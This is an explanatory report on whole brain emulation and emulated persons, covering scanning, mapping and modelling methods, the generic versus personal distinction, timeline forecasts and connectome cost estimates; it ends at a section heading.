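# Emulated persons: when they might arrive, and whether to do the philosophy and law early

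## What an emulated person is and what making one would take

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that reproduces the brain's internal workings, and therefore its owner's behavior. Nobody has yet built an emulation that specialists regard as fully accurate, even of a worm, and human emulation is still only a plan. An emulated person would be a whole brain emulation of a human that behaves as a person does. The term leaves open whether such a program would be conscious or have rights.

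In a hypothetical first case, a woman dies, and a laboratory preserves her brain, slices it and images the slices. Some years later, the laboratory starts a program that its engineers built from the images. The program greets her daughter by name and says that it is the woman who died. The daughter will want to know whether that is true, and somebody will have to decide who owns the house and whether the laboratory may switch the program off over the weekend. These are partly questions of philosophy and law. They are also partly questions of engineering, because there are much easier ways to make a computer produce the same claim, and the answers depend a good deal on which method the laboratory used.

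### Emulation and simulation

Science fiction has long used the idea, usually under the name of uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the first full engineering plan, *Whole Brain Emulation*, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop there in May 2007. They asked what capabilities a laboratory would need, how fine the scan would have to be, and which of their assumptions might be false. They left ethics and personal identity for later. Their central hypothesis was that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. A complete inventory of its parts, together with the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough.

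The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, a brain has a state x(t) at time t, inputs I and outputs O. Its state changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs depend on its state according to O(t) = g(x(t)). A program has its own state X and rules F and G. The program simulates the brain if, starting from a near enough state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the program's states and the brain's, so that the outputs match because the internal processes do.

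If an emulation had to match the original's behavior exactly, no brain could be emulated. A circuit of only three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might well have done.

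*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main recent survey of the field, keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation would either have the memory, as a physical trace copied from the brain, or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain, so no amount of training on it can recover that state.

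The example is slightly too simple as a test, since people also invent childhood memories in good faith, and a faithful copy would too. But it does clarify the opening scene. A chatbot that had read the dead woman's letters would also claim to be her, so the daughter can't learn anything from the claim alone.

Researchers use "simulation" and "emulation" more loosely than the definitions suggest. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the survey, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is different. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call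 an emulation a "mechanistic simulation". All three papers distinguish copying what a brain does from copying how it does it.

### Recording, mapping, modelling

A neuron is a cell that gathers electrical signals from other cells and, when enough arrive, fires a brief pulse called a spike. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spike affects the next neuron, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that to make a running program, researchers must be able to record living neurons, map the wiring of a dead brain, and build a model from both. The 2008 roadmap had a slightly different list (scan, interpret, simulate), which did not include recording from living animals as a separate item.

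Researchers record neural activity in two main ways. Electrodes in the tissue detect individual spikes to the millisecond, but usually from only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Optical methods use a microscope to watch neurons engineered to glow when active. They can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but too slowly to detect every spike. Researchers use the recordings to measure what they can't determine from the wiring, such as how readily a given cell fires, and to check the finished model.

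No experiment has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons in any species. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm is hard to record because, according to Schons, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. He expects whole-brain recording in mammals to stay infeasible in the near term, and human recordings come only from tiny patches of tissue in patients. So the laboratory in the opening scene would have almost no record of the dead woman's neural activity. It would have to infer how her neurons behaved from their structure and chemistry, which Schons calls speculative.

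Mapping starts after death. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice with an electron microscope. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the fruit fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software then follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice. It makes two kinds of mistake, splitting one neuron into pieces or joining two together, which people find and correct by proofreading. By Schons's figures, proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron, which is much larger and more branched, can take 40 hours or more.

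Expansion microscopy is another route. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel, by a factor of about twenty in recent work, until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain particular proteins in the swollen tissue, which helps because electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry.

Both routes destroy the brain, which is why the scene has to begin with a death. Some people hope that a very capable AI would find a gentler method. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives reasons to doubt this. A scan has to pick up features about 15 nanometres across in about 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and the methods that work on living brains are either far too coarse or reach only a millimetre deep. The memo, written with an AI model, presents this as a judgement from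 known physics, not a proof. Destructive scanning also gives the laboratory only one attempt, so if a protein that nobody stained for later turns out to matter, no one can go back and look for it.

The next step is to build the model, in which each digital neuron is a formula that turns inputs into spikes, and the connectome determines which formula feeds which. Work on the fruit fly shows how much a map can do by itself. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual one walking, cleaning its head and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, is about how much of this came from measurement. Its example is a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2024.

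Shiu's team took two things from the map: which neurons connect, and by how many synapses. Machine learning guessed from the images which chemical each synapse releases. Firing thresholds and other electrical properties were the same for every neuron in the brain, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Even so, when the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread over a few synapses to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as happens in a real fly at a drop of something sweet. The team then used light to activate in living flies the cells that the model had picked out. Some of the predictions held and some failed. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent during the exercise, and that the model neither flew nor learned. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 survey and owns equity in Eon Systems.)

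Learning is the largest thing that a wiring map leaves out. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and over days and weeks new ones form and old ones disappear. The update rules are the rules by which all this happens. The LessWrong memo sorts a brain's changes by how long they take:

- The response of a neuron to its inputs takes milliseconds, and its physics is well established.
- Brief changes in a synapse's strength last from a fraction of a second to some seconds.
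- Longer-lasting changes in strength build up over minutes to hours.
- The growth and loss of synapses takes days to weeks.

Less is known about the items further down the list. To learn the slow rules directly, researchers would have to watch the same synapses in an intact brain for days, but the microscopes that show synapses clearly enough can image a brain only once. Most existing models therefore keep the connections fixed. Such a model can react to what is in front of it but can't form new memories, which the daughter in the scene would soon notice. The memo's author would expect it to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

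Each of these steps is harder for a larger brain. The neuron counts and volumes below come from the website of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), and the last column shows how far mapping had progressed when the survey appeared.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ | complete, in about ten datasets |
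| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | about 1 mm³, partly proofread |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | about 1 mm³, hardly proofread |

A human brain has roughly 30 million times the volume of a fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project. It lists a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of computers and algorithms.

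### What a model needs before it counts

Since the term could apply to almost any brain model, the survey sets a minimum. To count as "whole brain", a model must include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. (The September 2025 version required 90% of the neurons.) Zanichelli and colleagues also require an accurate synapse-level connectome, a variety of cell types, and a time step fine enough to capture individual spikes. The neurons must be at least "point neurons", which fire realistically but have no shape.

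A model can have as many neurons as a human brain without copying any particular person's brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. Because they had no human connectome, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is about a million times too coarse to show it. They also cut the synapses to a fifth or a tenth of the real number.

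Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the minimum only makes a model a candidate, and that its faithfulness must be measured separately against the living animal. Their website's short list of conditions also omits learning. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons prefers a stricter working definition, which adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems such as hormones, and a virtual body, though he concedes that no official definition exists. The stricter list seems the better guide for an emulated person, because such a program must by definition behave as a person does, which includes learning.

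### Generic and personal emulations

An emulation can be generic or personal. A generic emulation draws on data from many brains and copies no individual, while a personal emulation keeps one individual's memories and character, as the scene with the daughter assumes. Sandberg and Bostrom drew a similar distinction in 2008, when they ranked criteria for a successful emulation. At their "species generic" level, the program shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn. At the "individual" level, it resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, they suggest, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise the emulation. They ranked consciousness and survival as the same person higher still, but declined to examine either.

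Schons expects the first emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving", since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough. If he is right, the first emulated person will have no past life to resume, and so no family or claim to property. It may have hundreds of tissue donors, none of whom agreed to become it. An emulation of a particular dead person, by contrast, would raise questions about that person's will, marriage, debts and any wishes they had stated about being copied.

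The distinction between the two will probably not be sharp in practice. The LessWrong memo argues that most of what makes people different lies in their wiring, so a laboratory could work out the update rules once and use them, with some adjustment, for every brain it scanned. A personal emulation would then run one person's connections on rules that came largely from other people's neurons. If those rules were slightly wrong, the result, according to the memo, would probably be someone recognisably similar whose learning, emotions and personality had shifted, as they might after long use of a drug.

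Generic emulations raise the moral question too. At Asimov Press, which published Schons's essay, a reader asked whether a human emulation faithful enough to be useful for experiments would also be a mind that deserves a biological human's protections. Schons replied that he shared the intuition, and that researchers would have to deal with it at a certain degree of sophistication. A generic emulation would also have no relatives to go to court on its behalf.

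## The view that human emulation is decades away

The best argument for a late date is that the necessary data would take a long time to collect. To build an emulated person, a laboratory would need an enormous number of measurements from tissue that has been fixed, sliced, stained and put under a microscope. Schons argues that chemistry and physics limit how fast this work can go, so faster computers do little to speed it up. He expects AI to shorten some steps a great deal, but there are dozens of steps, and many cannot start until the previous one is finished.

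The simplest example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, and biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. So for forty years, researchers could have run a worm's brain on a cheap computer if they had known the values that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as how easily each neuron fires.

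Recording a living brain helps, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that it is often not enough, because quite different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell the settings apart, researchers have to switch individual neurons on and off and see what changes. They can do this in worms, flies and mice, by genetically engineering neurons to respond to light, but not in living people. The best human recordings come from probes inserted during brain surgery, and they record about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes.

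Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The largest optical recordings today, made in mice, follow a million cells about 20 times a second, which gives nearly a million times fewer measurements. In his guide to the field, Schons puts whole-brain recording decades away for mice and centuries away for humans, "if not impossible".

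Schons proposes getting around this by predicting activity from structure. Researchers would record small pieces of brain in living animals, map the same pieces after death, and train software to predict the recordings from the maps. They could then apply the software to a whole mapped brain that nobody had recorded. A 2021 study of mouse cortex offers some encouragement, because it found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons thinks a proper test would cost $50 million to $100 million and take two to ten years. He knew of no such project in October 2025, and says the idea "might fail entirely".

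Even mapping a dead human brain would be difficult. Expanded 24-fold in gel, the brain would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh 19 tonnes. Images of it at synaptic detail would take up about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), and the world's total storage is somewhere between tens and hundreds of zettabytes. The first release of the largest mapped piece of human cortex, about a cubic millimetre, included only 104 proofread cells, and reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years. Software may soon do most of the proofreading, which is a large part of the case for an earlier date.

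### The Fudan simulation

The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons is good evidence that computers are not the main obstacle. It ran on processors with only 16 gigabytes of memory each. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), a preprint later updated, reports that one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. A simulated day would therefore take two to four months, but an emulation could run that slowly and still count as one.

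Most of the delay came from moving signals between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the connections between chips limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with very simple neurons would take about 20,000 current processors and would still run slowly for the same reason.

The Fudan model's weakness is that the team had to fit it to brain scan data. They scanned one of the authors with MRI and adjusted the model until its predicted blood-oxygen signal matched his. At rest, the average correlation was 0.93. They then had him look at pictures and rate how pleasant he found them. When they set the model's visual input region to match his scan and let the activity spread from there, the average correlation was 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

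Lu and colleagues fitted their model on a network of at most 200 million neurons. They then drew the full model's parameters from the resulting statistical distributions, without measuring any of its 47.8 trillion synapses. They report that larger networks built this way produce very similar signals, so an MRI scan can hardly distinguish a network from one with 400 times as many neurons.

Hardware could still matter. The Fudan neurons were simple, their synapses did not learn, and signals passed between them without the delays of a real brain. The team says it cut the number of synapses partly because bandwidth was limited. If a faithful emulation needs the detailed chemistry of each synapse, computing power could become a serious obstacle again.

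### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Skeptics can also point to two large projects that promised much more than they delivered. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent brain. Its most important recent model, released in 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex and has 4.2 million neurons, or about 2% of a rat's total. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with related goals and roughly €1 billion over ten years. When its funding ended in 2023, it had not simulated a human brain.

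How badly the second project failed depends on what it promised. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, an article from the rival Fudan project, says the aim was to simulate the whole human brain and that the effort "quickly fell apart". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* describes a more modest goal of building the infrastructure to simulate a "draft" human brain. The Fudan article counts The Virtual Brain, a model that doctors have tested in epilepsy treatment, among the project's most successful results. This model uses one set of equations for each brain region and doesn't simulate individual neurons.

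Blue Brain's difficulties came largely from a lack of data. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* argues that experiments will probably never supply a complete map of the brain, so researchers should work out general principles and use them to fill the gaps. Blue Brain's team did this by placing digital copies of known cell shapes in a virtual block of cortex, connecting them where their branches came close together, and removing connections until the number of synapses looked right. They also used data from mice in place of rats, and from adult animals in place of young ones. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the wiring of a brain built this way is realistic only "in the statistical sense".

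The two projects count as one precedent because they shared goals and the second grew partly out of the first. They show that a supercomputer and good statistics can't replace a wiring map, and that confident public promises about brain simulation deserve suspicion. They are less useful for predicting how long a project based on real wiring maps would take. When Blue Brain started, nobody had mapped a whole insect brain, but two complete fruit fly maps now exist.

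### Sandberg's model

The date that people cite most often comes from Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a method that suits problems with many uncertain parts. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats the process many times. Each of his 100,000 runs went as follows:

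1. The computer picks how much biological detail an emulation needs, usually something close to a detailed electrical model of each neuron. This determines the computing power required, C.
2. It picks a budget for buying computers, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold step within that range is equally likely.
3. It picks a future for computing power per dollar, M(t), by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical prices. The hardware is ready in the first year t when M(t) × B is at least C.
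4. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious work on brain-scale scanning to begin.
5. It picks how long scanning takes from then, typically about ten years.
6. It picks how long neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The first emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience). For example, in a run where hardware is ready in 2048, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, the first emulation arrives in 2055. The dates from all the runs form a distribution.

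Two median dates are in circulation, from different versions of the paper. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 gave 2059, and version 1.2 gave 2064 after Sandberg replaced the computer price data. In an appendix, he reruns the analysis with the older data and gets 2059 again, so the change of data accounts for the difference. In another appendix, he replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential, which never levels off.

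| | Versions 1.0 and 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.2, plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2059 | 2064 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2047–2074 | 2053–2080 | 2101–2129 |
| Runs in which computers never become good enough | 51% | 20% | none |
| Hardware is the last part to arrive | 32% | 56% | most runs |

The dates are all conditional on emulation happening eventually. Sandberg leaves out the runs in which computing power levels off too soon, and he assumes that neuroscientists can eventually interpret a scan. If the failed runs are included, version 1.2 gives a 40% chance by 2064. The earlier versions give about 25% by 2059 and never reach 50%. Sandberg warns against treating the share of failed runs as a real probability, but people who quote "50% by 2059" without that condition claim about twice what the model supports.

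The economist Robin Hanson criticised an early version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Under the S-curve, the price of computing falls until about 2040 and then almost stops falling for good. The largest possible budget never grows either, so in many runs nobody can ever afford an emulation. Hanson called this "crazy implausible". Computers would have to remain more expensive than brains forever, although brains are messy biological machines that seem far from optimal. A budget that never grows also implies that economic growth stops.

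The plain exponential in version 1.2 removes the permanent limit on computing, but it moves the median 51 years later because it follows the long historical trend, which is slower than the improvement after 2000. A faster exponential would give an earlier date, but the result would then depend on which years the forecaster chose to fit. Sandberg did not change the budget range, so the half of Hanson's objection that concerns the budget still applies.

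The model also gives less support to the argument from data than its date suggests. In version 1.2, hardware is the last part to arrive in most runs, while scanning is last in only 8%. Sandberg assumed that scanning would take about as long as the Human Genome Project and put no limit on its cost. Accounting for that cost would make the dates later. He also required the emulation to run at full speed. A project that accepted the Fudan team's speed would need only about a hundredth of the computing power, which would make the dates earlier. He describes the model as largely a combination of his "own guesses".

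What arrives last affects warning time, the period between a clear sign that human emulation is near and the first emulated person. If hardware is last, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because researchers will emulate small animals years before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period without apparent progress.

### Schons's dates and costs

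In a more recent estimate, Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation could therefore come between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. He gives no earlier dates because he means the central ones to be optimistic.

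His cost estimates are not quite consistent. In the same essay, he extrapolates from the mouse to estimate that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions each. The map alone would then cost more than the emulation that depends on it. The $100 billion may assume today's prices for microscopes and storage, in which case a project in the 2040s might pay much less. The gap is also within his tenfold margin of error. But if the higher figure is right, the map would cost about ten times as much as the Human Genome Project and about a third as much as the Apollo programme, adjusted for inflation. Governments have occasionally spent sums that large, but nobody has yet offered one for mapping a brain.

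The jump from mouse to human is optimistic as well. In his guide, Schons calculates that closing the thousandfold gap between the two brains would take about 20 years if costs fall at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. His optimistic date for a mouse emulation is the mid-2030s, which would put a human one in the mid-2050s. A date in the late 2040s requires costs to fall faster, as they did for DNA sequencing. The mouse date may also be too early. The emulation can't be finished before the mouse wiring map, which researchers expect to take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT.

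Schons's dates are also for a generic emulation. He gives no date for a personal one, which he considers even more speculative. The daughter in this report's opening scene would probably have to wait longer.

### What neuroscientists expect

Most neuroscientists who have given dates expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a large conference on computational neuroscience. The survey asked by what year someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human, and had respondents give the years for which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

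| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These neuroscientists expected the first emulated worm at about the time Schons, on his optimistic schedule, expects the first emulated human. But only about one in ten of them gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

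The 2125 figure is rough. Respondents had to choose from a list of years, and after 2095 the only options were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone whose estimate was 2110 had to pick a year at least 15 years off. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should not have attracted people with strong views about emulation. Some respondents commented that their answers were "wild speculation" or questioned what "emulation" meant.

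A difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap with Schons's forecast. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it copied. For a human, this is close to a personal emulation, which is harder to build than the generic kind Schons forecast.

Such numbers may also be unstable. Nobody seems to have repeated this survey, but researchers have run similar ones on AI several times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Changes in wording alone could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The neuroscientists were asked about a much more distant event, in a field where most of them do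 not work directly. Their answers are good evidence that the people closest to the biology see no quick route to a human emulation, but weak evidence for any particular year.

The disagreement with Schons should become easier to judge within about ten years, because the two sides already disagree about the smallest animals. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or fish by about 2034 if someone pays for it, while the median neuroscientist gave a 10% chance of emulating even a worm by 2035. If a laboratory succeeds with a fly by then, the survey's later dates will look too cautious, but if a well-funded attempt fails, the late 2040s will no longer be a realistic date for a human emulation.

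## The view that emulation could come much sooner

Proofreading accounts for much of the wait in the later forecasts, and software has recently become much better at it. People who expect emulation early argue that the cost of mapping a brain is about to fall sharply, so forecasts based on past prices are out of date. The mouse is the best test of this argument because researchers have published detailed costs and dates for a complete mouse connectome.

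### The 2023 estimate

The usual starting point is *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical charity Wellcome. It estimates what mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 microscopes about five years. The images would fill about 500 petabytes (500,000 terabytes). Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

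Wellcome estimated that the manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. The fruit fly map took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, and involved 287 researchers and a number of volunteers.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne 2024) puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost. But its breakdown adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons through them, so proofreading's share is about 86% at the bottom of the range and reaches 95% only at the top. Either way, better microscopes alone could not have made the map affordable.

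Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California developing one of the new tools. In December 2024 he predicted a complete mouse map within five years, at a hundredth of the cost or less. In a 2026 essay, Schons described a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million. The two forecasts are very similar, and Schons thanks Payne in his acknowledgements, so they probably shouldn't count as independent. Later in the essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions" and only that of later ones in the tens of millions.

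### Three tools and the costs they cut

Expansion microscopy reduces the cost of imaging. A light microscope can't separate points closer together than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter in a brain are 10 or 20 times smaller. If the tissue is expanded twentyfold, details that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, and an ordinary microscope can distinguish them. Payne expects light microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at about a tenth of the cost.

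The drawback is bulk, because tissue that swells twentyfold in every direction takes up 8,000 times the space. A mouse brain of about 450 cubic millimetres would become 3.6 litres of gel. The method is still improving. *ONE microscopy* (Shaib, Alawieh and Rizzoli, August 2026) gives procedures for seeing the shapes of individual proteins with a conventional microscope. Such detail could help someone who needs to know a synapse's chemistry, but the main difficulty in mapping a mouse brain is the volume of tissue.

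E11's protein barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading. In an electron microscope image every neuron is grey, so where two thin branches touch, software can easily follow the wrong one. E11's method, called PRISM, marks the neurons beforehand. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, tried it on mice:

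1. They injected the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with a mixture of viruses. Each virus carried the gene for one of 18 protein tags.
2. Each infected neuron picked up a random selection of the viruses and filled with the matching tags. Since each tag can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes.
3. At least three weeks later, the team killed the mice, sliced their brains and swelled the slices fivefold.
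4. They stained some of the tags with antibodies, took images, stripped off the stain with heat and started again. Twelve rounds of imaging covered the 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.
5. Software traced the neurons by shape and barcode together, then joined broken pieces whose barcodes matched.

With the barcodes, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making a mistake as it could with single-colour images. The corrections needed fell from 1,466 to 690. In a test region, joining the pieces by barcode then reduced the main error score by another 44%. This is progress, but far short of a hundredfold saving, and the team did not compare PRISM with the best tracing from electron microscopes.

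Park and colleagues also imaged only about 0.01 cubic millimetres, or one part in 45,000 of a mouse brain, and only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in it carried any tag. Their simulations suggest that once about 5,000 cells are labelled, only half of them have a unique barcode. Using 30 tags instead of 18 would allow about a billion barcodes, which the team thinks could be enough for every cell in a mouse brain.

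PRISM has a further problem in humans, because neurons have to make the tags while alive. The woman in this report's opening scene would have needed virus injections throughout her brain some weeks before she died.

PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025, also reduces proofreading, but it works on ordinary grey images. The program cuts the images into fragments of neurons and proposes ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores how much each combined shape looks like a real neuron. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports that the error rate fell about tenfold in a test on all the axons (the long output fibres of neurons) in a block of mouse cortex. The developers calculate that proofreading a whole mouse brain would be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed, which is the source of the "80-fold" figure.

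Dividing 100,000 person-years by 84 leaves about 1,200 person-years of work, but other figures suggest that more would remain. In 2026 Google improved PATHFINDER by training it on artificial neurons. This reduced errors by 4.4%, according to TheNote's *AI-generated synthetic neurons*, and would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, according to 4o4 AI's *AI generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*. If the time saved is proportional to the errors removed, a mouse brain would have taken about 3,600 person-years before the change. Schons gives PATHFINDER's proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 3,300 person-years, which is still about a hundred times the work that went into the fly.

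In *ConnectomeBench2* (June 2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues, who are building these tools, still describe proofreading as "the rate-limiting step". They released 716,485 expert proofreading decisions with the paper so that others could train software on them.

The table below applies the claimed savings to the 2023 estimate. The savings on imaging and tracing are Payne's forecasts.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Claimed saving | Cost afterwards |
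|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10-fold, from expansion and light microscopes | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | about $800 million | 10- to 100-fold, from more efficient software | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | about 80-fold, from PATHFINDER | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | about $120–370 million |

So $100 million is slightly below the most favourable total, and "low hundreds of millions" is a better summary. Even that assumes PATHFINDER would do as well on light microscope images as on electron microscope images. If proofreading takes 3,500 person-years, it would cost about $250 million at $70,000 a year, the rate implied by Wellcome's lower figure.

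Storage costs could also change the total. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software will have to compress them as they arrive. A laboratory that threw away the raw images could not go back to them if it later found a mistake in the software.

### The cost per neuron

The longer trend in the cost of mapping neurons gives another check on the dates. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. (Schons cites this figure for fruit flies, while Zanichelli and colleagues cite it for larval zebrafish.) The cost fell by a factor of 165, or about 7.4 halvings, over the 38 years to 2024, which is one halving roughly every five years.

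Mammalian neurons cost more. Schons estimates that proofreading a single rodent neuron costs about $1,000. He calculates that to map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Target cost per neuron | $10 | $0.01 |
| Reduction needed from $1,000 | 100-fold | 100,000-fold |
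| Time needed at the old pace | 34 years | 86 years |
| Time left after one 80-fold cut | about 2 years | about 53 years |

An 80-fold cut brings $1,000 down to $12.50, which almost meets the mouse target but is still 1,250 times the human one. People who expect a cheap mouse map soon therefore have a reasonable case, but a cheap human map would require further breakthroughs almost as large as PATHFINDER and barcoding together were supposed to be.

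The trend is only a rough guide because it compares a worm with a fly or a fish and rests on little more than its two end points. The starting cost is also uncertain. At $1,000 per neuron, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion, but Wellcome's estimate implies $100 to $300 per neuron. An 80-fold cut from Wellcome's figure would bring proofreading to between $1 and $4 per neuron. Imaging and tracing at 2023 prices would add about $15 per neuron, so the mouse project would need savings there too.

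Governments might also be willing to pay more than $1 billion for a human map. Zanichelli and colleagues use a budget of $100 billion, which allows a little over $1 per neuron. In their summary, they project that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030. To fall that far from $100 in 2024, it would have to halve about every 11 months, compared with every five years in the past.

Mapping a human brain would be expensive even with perfect proofreading software. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. If expansion microscopy cut the cost of imaging a mouse brain to $20 million to $30 million, imaging a human brain at the same price per cubic millimetre would still cost $50 billion to $80 billion. Any large further saving would have to come from faster microscopes and cheaper ways of preparing tissue.

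### Programmes and companies with dates

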